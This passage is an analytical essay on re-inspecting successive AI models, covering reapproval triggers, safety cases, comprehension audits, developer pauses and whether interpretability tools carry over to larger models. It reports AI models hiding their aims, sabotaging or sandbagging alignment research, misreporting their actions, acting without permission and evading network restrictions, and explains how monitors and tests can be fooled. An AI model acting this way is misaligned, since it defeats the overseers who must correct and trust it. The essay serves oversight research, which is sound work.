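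Christiano is less optimistic about how people will use the lessons. Engineers usually fix a problem because their product doesn't work until they do. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions, though not much harder for science. He also doubts that there will be a clear warning that everyone accepts, and expects only a short time between weak systems and very strong ones. A regulator could apply some of that pressure by refusing approval until a developer had explained a failure, if it was willing to do so even for small failures.

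*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds that a slow takeoff seems more likely to end well but is not clearly safer in every respect. In a slow takeoff, AI would transform the economy and society well before it became superhuman. Inspectors would have more to learn from, but they would be working in a quickly changing world.

### Tools and the person who reads them

Even if inspectors see plenty of failures, their brains stay the same. On an internet forum, one participant worried that a superintelligence could play dumb and tell its makers what they wanted to hear. Another answered that the makers could look inside the machine, since it is not a black box. A sceptic replied that past a certain complexity, the makers would not understand what they saw. He asked the second participant to imagine a few million threads (streams of instructions that a computer runs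 at the same time) running different code and affecting one another.

The optimist said he did not expect a person to read all this. People would use tools that do not improve themselves, such as theorem provers, which check mathematical proofs mechanically, programs that look for faults in code, and sandboxes, closed environments for running programs safely. The AI would also have to record the computation behind each of its actions, its long-term memories and any changes it made to itself. An auditor would check only part of the record, and cryptography would prevent the AI from knowing in advance which part. In effect, the optimist said, people would have a lie detector to use when they asked the AI about its goals.

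The sceptic replied that whatever tools people used, a human brain would still have to judge the results, and it can handle only a low level of complexity. He asked how well someone with an IQ of 60 could use a lie detector to discover what someone with an IQ of 150 wanted to hide. The optimist pointed out that every other plan for safe AI also relies on a human brain to make the final judgment.

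Inspectors can rely on a result without understanding everything behind it. A Geiger counter, for example, lets people measure radiation they cannot sense. Similarly, a theorem prover can check a proof a million lines long, and its user needs to understand only what the proof shows. A person can understand a result such as "this program never changes this part of memory", however clever the program is.

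Random checks have a similar advantage, because the auditor's work need not grow with the system. If an auditor checks a random 1% of the entries in a record, and 300 entries are false, the chance of checking at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But if the AI needs only one false entry, the chance of checking it is 1%. In either case, the auditor also has to recognise that the entry is false.

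So the tools work best when people can state exactly what they are looking for, but nobody can yet write "this system will not harm people" as a theorem. The optimist's proposal also relied on an AI designed with readable reasoning and a readable highest goal. Neither is written out inside today's neural networks. Someone would first have to find the reasoning and the goal in the network, and the tools for doing that are still incomplete. Christiano considers Yudkowsky too pessimistic about these tools, but agrees that the problem seems hard.

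The tools also need testing. People trust a Geiger counter because someone has tested it on sources of known radiation. Inspectors can test a lie detector for AI in the same way, but only on systems weaker than the one they need to inspect. Gradual development helps by keeping that gap small, but it does not remove the sceptic's concern that the next system might be the first to understand the tool well enough to fool it.

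### Approved systems as inspectors

The sceptic's objection would be much weaker if the inspectors included AI systems, whose abilities are not fixed. Hibbard expected safe AI systems to check one another's designs. Leike's *Alignment MVP* (2022) gives a more detailed proposal for an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems. MVP stands for "minimum viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product good enough to use.

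Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work much faster and try many ideas at once. It would not need internet access, and it would not have to tell people everything it knew, as long as it sometimes told them something helpful. People would judge its proposals, perhaps with the help of AI they already trusted. Leike thinks this is feasible because it is often easier to evaluate an idea than to come up with it. He wonders how good the best of 100 ideas from a future model would be, or the best of a million.

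OpenAI adopted a version of the plan in July 2023, when it announced a "Superalignment" team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's four-year plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher at about human level and then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it.

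The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defends the wider idea in *AI for AI safety* (2025), which describes two feedback loops. In one, better AI helps developers build still better AI. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next systems safe, judge how dangerous those systems are, and hold back development when necessary. He wants the safety loop to either outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If AI speeds up only capability work, he expects human inspectors and researchers to run out of time.

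Much of the work he has in mind is inspection. AI systems already label parts of neural networks, read other models' written reasoning for signs of cheating, and search experiment records for deceptive behaviour. In future they might design and run tests, or help write and assess safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. He also suggests that AI could help governments inspect projects without exposing the projects' secrets.

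The best time for this is what Carlsmith calls the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety enormously but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He wants developers to stay there as long as possible and use the time for safety work. He admits that stopping there is uncomfortable, because the systems would be close to dangerous and good at making themselves more dangerous. He also understands why people distrust anyone who plans to race toward dangerous AI and stop at the last second.

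In a second essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith compares Leike's route with one on which humans do all the work. He argues that building an aligned AI researcher at the level of the best human experts should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher and then use its help. Leike's route might succeed even if the human-only route is impossible. Carlsmith also thinks that any AI able to take over would probably be able to do alignment research at that level, so people will probably have capable enough systems before they lose control. The difficulty is getting those systems to do the work honestly.

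Critics of Leike's proposal think people will be bad at telling whether an alignment idea is good. They argue that reviewers who choose the ideas that look best to them will choose misleading ideas as well as good ones. One commenter illustrated this with made-up numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible documents would convince a reviewer that they contained a good alignment proposal, but only 2^100 of them did. A system that wrote one of the convincing documents at random would have a 1 in 2^100 chance of writing a good one. Asking the reviewer to choose the most convincing of a million would not help much, because the system already produces convincing documents.

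A defender answered that the same argument would apply to proposals written by people, who do sometimes write good ones. The critic replied that human researchers know how they reached their ideas and can show their reasoning to colleagues who think in similar ways. An AI might find it easier to invent reasoning that people would accept than to actually reason that way. Leike's answer in his essay is that if people cannot recognise a good proposal, even with help from AI, they will not be able to adopt good proposals from humans either. That is a fair point against anyone who would rather leave the work to people, but it does not reassure someone who thinks that neither people nor AI can do it.

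Carlsmith suggests starting with the research that is easiest to check, such as experiments with measurable results and work that formal methods can verify. AI could do much of this research and use it to improve how people check the rest. He also distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A reader who cannot follow a textbook on string theory may still trust it because of who wrote it and how. But good evidence about the process is harder to get with AI, and a system with bad aims could sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly.

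MIRI's leaders, as Carlsmith understands them, think that AI will remain unhelpful or dangerous to use for safety work until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves. They do not expect ordinary human researchers to manage that, so they would pause AI development for a long time and try to enhance human intelligence first. Carlsmith is willing to support research on enhancement, but worries that it would require a longer pause than governments could achieve. He thinks people should make a very serious attempt to use AI for safety work before giving up on that approach.

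A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* raises the more practical concern that developers might find a way to generate much better training data, and that progress could then jump from systems that can do research on their own to superintelligence. It would be hard to stop in the useful period between the two, even if everything before it had been gradual. Leike had also noticed that the AI he wanted would be similar in design to one that speeds up AI development more than it speeds up alignment. He thought this might matter little, because developers were likely to automate AI research anyway.

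Even Christiano does not think a chain of approved inspectors would work forever. He compares AI training to breeding people for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction. He thinks that if the smartest friendly people at each stage ran the programme carefully, it would plausibly break down only at a level very far beyond present human abilities. The chain would be enough if it lasted until later systems found something better, but each stage would depend on the previous inspectors having correctly judged which candidates were friendly.

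## The view that each new version must be inspected again before it is allowed

A regulator who doubts that anyone can predict how long such a chain would hold can instead approve only the version that inspectors have examined. When a system changes enough, its approval lapses, and its developers wait for a new inspection before going further, however long that takes.

People who disagree about gradual development can accept most of this view, because it does not require a theory of how an AI's aims change as its abilities grow. But someone has to decide how much change requires a new inspection, and the inspection has to work on each later version too.

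In September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was testing its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It found that the newer model was less honest with users about which actions it had taken and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release, as Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. If OpenAI had treated its approval of GPT-6 Astra as covering the successor, it would have released a worse-behaved model. The tests still worked on the newer model, at least for these faults.

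A successor can also inherit a fault that inspectors will miss if they look only at the latest changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on a system in which one AI agent rewrites a second agent and its own method of rewriting. Some of the benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, which no trusted authority has vouched for, so the first agent gave the second a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. An inspector who compared one of those later versions with the version just before it would have found the same instruction in both.

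### How much change is enough

Developers change their models constantly, so inspectors who started over after every change would never finish. A workable rule needs to specify which changes end the old approval.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced this problem with AI in medical devices, such as programs that read scans. Ordinarily a manufacturer needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since Congress changed the law in 2022, the manufacturer can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will make and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, though changes outside the plan generally still need one.

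For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours might plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, and promise to keep an update only if it misses no more tumours than before on a fixed set of test images. The original approval then covers the updates, because the FDA has in effect inspected them in advance. The test is suitable because doctors can find out which patients had tumours and the program's purpose stays the same. But the developer of a frontier model cannot list the abilities that its next training run will produce, and nobody has a set of known correct answers for checking a model's aims.

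The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, normally requires independent outside evaluation of a new model. A developer can skip this evaluation for a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons, if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with an older "safe reference model". To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also know of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would increase the risk.

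A much more capable successor will rarely meet these conditions, so they mainly help developers release smaller or cheaper versions of a model they have already assessed. Their weakness is that benchmark scores measure a model's capabilities, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra's faults lay in its tendencies. The third condition covers tendencies, but only the differences that the developer knows about, and a developer that skips the outside evaluation is less likely to know about them.

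Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to tie retesting to compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Under the 2023 version, Anthropic had to test again after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms, and every three months in case further training or new tools had made a model more capable. The 2024 version kept the fourfold threshold but replaced the three-month interval with six months' worth of improvements from further training or new tools. Below both limits, Anthropic could rely on its earlier assessment.

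OpenAI's first framework set a smaller interval, with tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Another post, *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, argues for the smaller interval by citing research on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. That ability emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so another ability could change the risk over a threefold increase or less. A developer that waited for a fourfold increase before testing would then find out too late.

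The rule also has to compare each version with the last one inspectors examined, rather than with its immediate predecessor. If each version uses 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, no single step comes near a factor of four, but the fourth successor uses about five times (1.5^4) as much as the original.

Compute is easy to measure, and developers can plan inspections around it. But in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticises the companies for setting numerical thresholds without rigorous justification. No known law connects a model's aims to the size of its training run. OpenAI hopes to make better-behaved models by giving the base model of GPT-6.1 Astra more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). If that works, the models will behave very differently without a new base model.

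Anthropic replaced this system in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company now publishes a Risk Report on the overall danger from its models every three to six months and maintains a roadmap of planned safety work. Its top executives, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can each veto a big advance in capability. The timing of a new review now depends mainly on the calendar, and also on the company's judgement of what counts as a big advance. Regular reports can cover changes that a compute threshold would miss, but OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's successor within a month, and at that speed several versions could appear between reports. Anthropic also largely decides how much of an earlier analysis to reuse. Mowshowitz regards version 3.0 as a plan rather than a set of commitments, since Anthropic can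 change it at any time.

Most of the company policies that METR collects in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also set thresholds for what a model can do, regardless of how much it has changed. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes the general form, in which a model with a certain dangerous capability must have certain protections in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". These thresholds are closer to what matters than compute is, but a model can become less honest without crossing any of them.

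By the start of December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass one. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report from a Greek technology site, the limits would be based on a different measure, perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in five would have a perplexity of 5, and a better one that always gave it one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

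OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their figures and that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. These are serious faults in a trigger for inspection. Perplexity also does not measure a model's aims, but this is less serious because a trigger only has to determine when inspectors look. OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first limit to focus on monitorability, which it has found gets worse as models become more capable. A crude trigger is good enough if it prompts an inspection whenever the things inspectors care about might have changed. Some of these inspections will waste time, but missing a change would leave an uninspected system in use.

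### Approvals that state when they lapse

A general trigger for reinspection has to suit every model, but a safety case can set its own because, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, it argues only that a system is safe enough in a given context. Developers can list the premises of that argument and state in advance what observations would show each one to be false. The approval lapses when inspectors make one of those observations, even if no one has trained a new model.

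*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments that a developer might use. The premises and expiry conditions below illustrate how each might work.

| Argument | Possible premise | What would end the approval |
|---|---|---|
| The system is unable to cause a catastrophe | It cannot complete the main steps of a large cyberattack | It completes one of them, or gains a tool that does |
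| Safeguards would stop it | A monitor catches nearly all the attacks that testers stage | More of the attacks get past, or people use the system where there is no monitor |
| It could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to | It behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test | Further training, or a difference between its conduct in tests and in use |
| Trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe | The advisers' earlier judgements proved correct | An important judgement proves wrong |

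The first argument is the easiest to check, but it is also the first to fail as systems improve. When it fails, the system is not necessarily dangerous, but the developer must rely on an argument that is harder to prove. Regulators who see only a series of approvals might not notice that each one rests on weaker evidence than the last.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

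Some of OpenAI's guidelines could serve as conditions under which permission for a training run expires. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, from The Indian Express, says developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block it from going further. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist should each be able to veto a run.

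Developers should also be able to trace a misaligned model's contributions to other models, such as training data it wrote or answers it graded. Without a record of these, inspectors who withdrew one model's approval would not know which other approvals to reconsider. They would need to know because problems can pass from one model to another, as the inherited instruction to skip certificate checks did.

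Someone also has to notice when a condition is met. In August 2026 OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its models' activity. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and automated investigators follow up anything suspicious. When an alert signals a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

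OpenAI's September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review each time a model moves to a new stage, from closed research environments to employee use and then to public release. A model can therefore need a new review without having changed. During training, OpenAI relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes that keep the model off the internet, but after release it relies more on the model's own good behaviour. The EU Code similarly requires developers to update their report on a model if something has materially undermined their reasons for accepting its risks. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools and more computing power for each answer.

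### Whether the builders still understand their work

Developers have to understand what they have built before they can write a safety case for it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, worry that developers are losing this understanding, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It proposes that developers should have to show outside auditors that they understand their own work before they can continue it.

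The auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to the training procedure, study it privately, and then call in the people responsible for it at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, those people would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display documents but not to analyse them or answer questions. No one would have to know everything, but at least one person in the room would have to give an adequate answer on each important aspect.

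The contributors would need to know some subjects better than others. They would need a deep understanding of the architecture and design, how the software behaves, and the process that produced it. For the main findings and the analysis of results, auditors would accept good familiarity and evidence of proper care. The contributors would need only a limited understanding of the model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour, and would not have to explain them any better than the rest of the industry can.

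If the contributors failed, the company would have to stop developing that work, and any release that depended on it, until they had fixed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its authority to release anything and have to withdraw affected releases. Individuals would not be disciplined, because Bodkin and colleagues want people to admit what they do not know.

Auditors could detect a widespread loss of understanding by checking only a sample of projects. If 25% of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have about a 99% chance (1 − 0.75^17) of including at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same 17 audits would include one just 58% of the time, and reaching 99% would take 90 audits. To find rarer failures, auditors would therefore have to choose suspicious projects rather than pick at random.

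Bodkin and colleagues offer evidence that human attention is declining. They studied code changes in public projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024, when they could detect no AI-written changes, with late 2025 to June 2026. People other than the author still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes with such signs. For accounts that submitted changes in bulk, the share of changes that a human reviewed fell from about half to under 30%, or to about 40% counting only projects that were active throughout.

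Reviewers may be writing fewer comments per line because they have far more code to read. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.83 times as much code as in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments as before, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level. Reviewers may be trying as hard as ever, but the fall would still be bad news for a company that relies on them. The figures come from public projects, though, and AI companies may review their private code differently.

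Nobody could pass the audits if they did not exempt model internals. But because of this exemption, a team could pass with full marks and still be unable to say whether its model was safe, since the danger may lie in what the network learned. Bodkin and colleagues accept that the audits would give early warning and slow automated research, but would not make it safe. No frontier company has tried the audits yet.

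### Slowing down for the inspectors

Auditors could do this work only from inside a company, over months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for evaluators with that kind of access in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay. He considered this urgent because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. Bodkin and colleagues also credit him with proposing checkpoints based on capability. The two proposals complement each other, since checkpoints define when a company should wait, and evaluators who already know the system need less time to inspect the new version. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power for research on capabilities and make companies wait before using a new model for AI research.

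Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators access, on different terms. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The public should therefore learn the rough limits of the evaluators' knowledge, which matters if anyone is to rely on their findings for the next version.

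The companies have also slowed down at times. In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, after a model in training got around its network restrictions. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom reports that it made this decision independently of any safety incident.

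These delays are short compared with a thorough inspection. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will take four months, almost three times as long as Anthropic's delay. A regulator who demanded an inspection that thorough for every version would delay releases far longer than companies have so far chosen to, unless the inspectors could reuse much of their earlier work.

Amodei has moved from voluntary promises to proposals for legislation on the pace of frontier development. He presented them a few hours before OpenAI published its plan for capability limits. OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have.

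### Rivals who do not wait

A company that waits alone may lose its lead. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Its 2025 framework already let it adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the overall level of risk did not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. An approval system with that exception depends partly on how the least careful competitor behaves.

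OpenAI prefers international standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* describes them as a way to solve the collective action problem, in which each company would accept a delay if the others did. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz suggested a quicker and less formal arrangement, in which Anthropic could hold back its next top model until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up. He did not want Anthropic to promise this publicly, because an agreement between competitors might cause legal trouble.

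Competition makes repeated inspection harder to enforce, but it is not a reason to give up inspection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a leading company, and a better inspection there could have prevented harm regardless of what its rivals were doing. Competition is a stronger objection to long delays. If a careful company waits a year for inspection and a careless one builds the same system in the meantime, the main effect of the inspection is that the careless company builds it first.

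### Repeating a method that has failed

An inspector can also repeat an old test on time, on the right version, and learn nothing from it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that employees saw while using a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught these failures, so the model would have kept passing if the company had only repeated those tests. Instead, the company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. It could recover this way because the failures were visible and people survived them.

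OpenAI considers fixed tests useful for comparing generations of models and catching recurring faults, but acknowledges that they cover only known risks and that models can learn to recognise them, as РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports. MIRI's researchers go further, arguing in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that any list of warning signs will be incomplete in potentially fatal ways, because a system that surpasses people in unprecedented ways may do things that nobody could have thought to list.

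The forum post *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* warns of safeguards that work for a few months and then fail against a much more capable model. It calls on companies to publish their criteria before they decide whether a model meets them. That would stop a company from lowering its criteria to fit the model, but the published criteria could still depend on a test that no longer works.

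Regulators could deal with this by making approvals of the inspection method expire too. Before inspecting a successor, inspectors would have to find faults that other people had planted in a system of about the same capability. If they missed too many, the successor would stay unapproved, even if it had passed every test. Most present rules, by contrast, let a developer proceed unless someone finds a problem. Development would then halt whenever the inspectors failed, possibly for a long time, since nobody knows when a better method will arrive. MIRI's leaders would welcome that, but a company that expects its rivals to carry on would have a strong reason to dispute the inspectors' score.

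## Do tools that read a model's internals keep working on larger models?

A model that hides its aims may pass every test of its behaviour, but its network still has to compute what to hide. An inspector who could read that computation would not have to rely on how the model behaves. To inspect a successor, inspectors can reuse the tool they built for the earlier version or build a new one by the same method. Researchers have tried both, though only on models that are not far smarter than people.

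### What the tools read

When a language model processes a text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word. Activations change with the text, while the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, stay the same.

Researchers treat a list of 4,000 activations as a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. If the average point for cheerful reviews differs from the average for angry ones, the line between the two averages gives a direction for sentiment. Adding that direction to the activations often changes the tone of what the model writes.

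A probe is a test that uses a direction in a model's activations. Researchers fit a simple classifier to the model's activations on labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and then apply it to new examples. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to rebuild the model's activations. It does this by adding up a few directions at a time from a set of thousands or millions. These directions are called features. People then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name it.

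A circuit is a set of parts in a network that together do one job, such as choosing the right closing bracket. To test a proposed circuit, researchers disrupt all the other parts and check whether the model can still do the job.

### Sparse autoencoders on small and large models

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder to a single-layer network, too simple to be useful, and found thousands of features, many of which people could name. A year later, the method also worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use, where they found millions of features. One was for the Golden Gate Bridge, and others related to deception and unsafe code.

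Then in 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. Ordinary probes detected harmful intent in users' messages better than classifiers built on the autoencoders' features, and the team gave the technique a lower priority. Sparse autoencoders still found nameable features in large models, but these did not help much with a task that an inspector would care about.

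The features are also unstable. Two inspectors who train a sparse autoencoder on the same model and data will get partly different features if they start from different random numbers. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that even the features that matter most to the model differed between runs in five of the ten models they studied. Of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage, at least 43 on average were missing from a second run.

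In these models, almost all the variation in the activations lies along a single direction that has little to do with what the text means. An autoencoder can build this direction out of features in many ways, and each run produces a different one. The direction also inflates a standard measure of an autoencoder's quality, the share of the variation it reproduces. On Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the autoencoder reproduced 99.96% of the variation. But about 99.9% lay along that one direction, and the autoencoder missed a third of the rest.

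Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raises the share of the top 50 features that recur in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But only about half of all features recur, much as before.

Model size does not explain the problem. Before the correction, about 6% of the top features recurred in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and about 6% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, 38% recurred, and in a Gemma model with 9 billion, 92% did. So a tool can break on a successor that is no larger, because of an incidental property of the successor's network. An inspector could catch this particular fault by running the tool twice and comparing the results.

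### Carrying a tool from one model to another

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether a tool built on one model works on another. They tried all 110 ordered pairs of 11 open models, which came from five families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they gave both models the same prompts and fitted a linear map, a table of numbers used to predict the second model's activations from the first's. They then used the map to transfer a tool from the first model to the second, without any labelled examples from the second.

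They carried three tools. One is a probe that detects whether a review is positive. Another is a direction for correctness, which chooses between the possible answers to a question. The third is a direction associated with refusing requests, and it serves here only to measure how strongly a carried direction affects a model's behaviour. For the two directions, they compared the carried tool with one built on the second model itself:

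recovery = (result with the carried tool − result with no tool) ÷ (result with the model's own tool − result with no tool)

For example, Llama-3.1-70B answered 58% of a set of science questions correctly without a tool and 82% with its own tool, a gain of 24 points. A tool carried over from another model that raised the score to 76% would add 18 points, for a recovery of 18 ÷ 24, or 75%.

Recovery depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map. One version used 5,400 ordinary questions, and another added unlabelled prompts like those the tool has to read, such as questions with candidate answers attached.

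| Tool | Ordinary questions only | With relevant prompts added |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness on science questions (recovery) | 16% | 88% |
| Correctness on questions that invite common misconceptions (recovery) | 77% | 98% |
| Refusal (recovery) | 54% | 102% |
| Sentiment probe (accuracy; the model's own probe scored 89.5%) | 81.7% | 89.6% |

With relevant prompts, the difference in size mattered little. The refusal direction from a model with 1 billion parameters had 101% of the native direction's effect in a model with 70 billion, and the larger model's direction had 96% of the native effect in the smaller one. Random directions had almost no effect, so the results cannot come from simply disturbing the model.

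The relevant prompts make such a difference because the activations used to fit a map must vary along a direction to show what that direction corresponds to in the other model. Armstrong and colleagues fit their maps with a penalty, λ, that most strongly shrinks the directions in which the data vary little. Along a main direction of variation, the map passes on a share s ÷ (s + λ), where s measures how much the data vary in that direction. With λ = 1, a direction with s = 9 keeps 90% of its strength, and one with s = 0.1 keeps only about 9%.

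The coverage score is the share of the tool's length that remains after this shrinking. For the refusal tool, average recovery was 99% in runs with a score of at least 0.95 and 4% in runs with a score below 0.8. The ordinary questions included 600 from the science set, but without candidate answers. The correctness direction is applied to a question together with an answer, so its coverage was only 0.58.

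This is encouraging for inspectors, because they can label examples on an early version that they understand and then use the tool on a successor. They can also calculate the coverage score without labels, so they can use it to catch a bad reading before they trust it. But good coverage will be hard to get for the tools they most want. A deception detector would need a map fitted on prompts that make both models represent deception. If the successor deceives only in situations that nobody has thought to stage, the map will not cover those situations.

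Even with a perfect detector, regulators would have to apply the method again to each larger model, because the earlier result would not carry over. Armstrong and colleagues also tested only directions and a simple probe, and leave open whether sparse autoencoder features and circuits would transfer as well.

### Circuits are harder to carry

An inspector could learn more from a circuit than from a probe, because a circuit shows how the network reaches its answer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made circuits easier to read by training small networks with most of their connections set to zero. The networks learned to complete Python code. One used just nine connections to determine whether a piece of text should end with a single or double quotation mark.

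Another circuit counted how deeply one list sat inside another. It did this by averaging over the whole text, so the researchers predicted that longer lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The network did make these mistakes, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. MIRI's researchers want regulators to demand this kind of understanding, which lets people predict a failure before anyone has seen it.

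But each of these simple circuits took a researcher about a day to understand. Sparse networks are also very inefficient to train, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of active connections. They think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, though they have early results from using them to explain ordinary networks.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to carry circuits from smaller models to larger ones. They scored each part of the smaller model by its importance to a task, and trained a conversion table to turn these into scores for the larger model's parts. They then tested how well the larger model did the task using only its highest-scoring parts. They averaged the results over circuits of different sizes, on a scale where 1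 roughly matches the whole model's performance and a random choice of parts gets about 0.25.

The table below gives their results for multiple-choice questions. Shao and colleagues calculate recovery by dividing the carried circuit's score by the score of a circuit found directly in the larger model, so even a random choice gets some credit. The last column subtracts the random score before dividing, as Armstrong and colleagues' formula would.

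| Models (billions of parameters) | Carried circuit | Circuit found directly | Recovery | Recovery above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1 to 3 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | about 105% |
| Llama-3, 1 to 8 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | about 34% |
| Llama-3, 3 to 8 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | about 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | about 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 to 3 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | about 14% |
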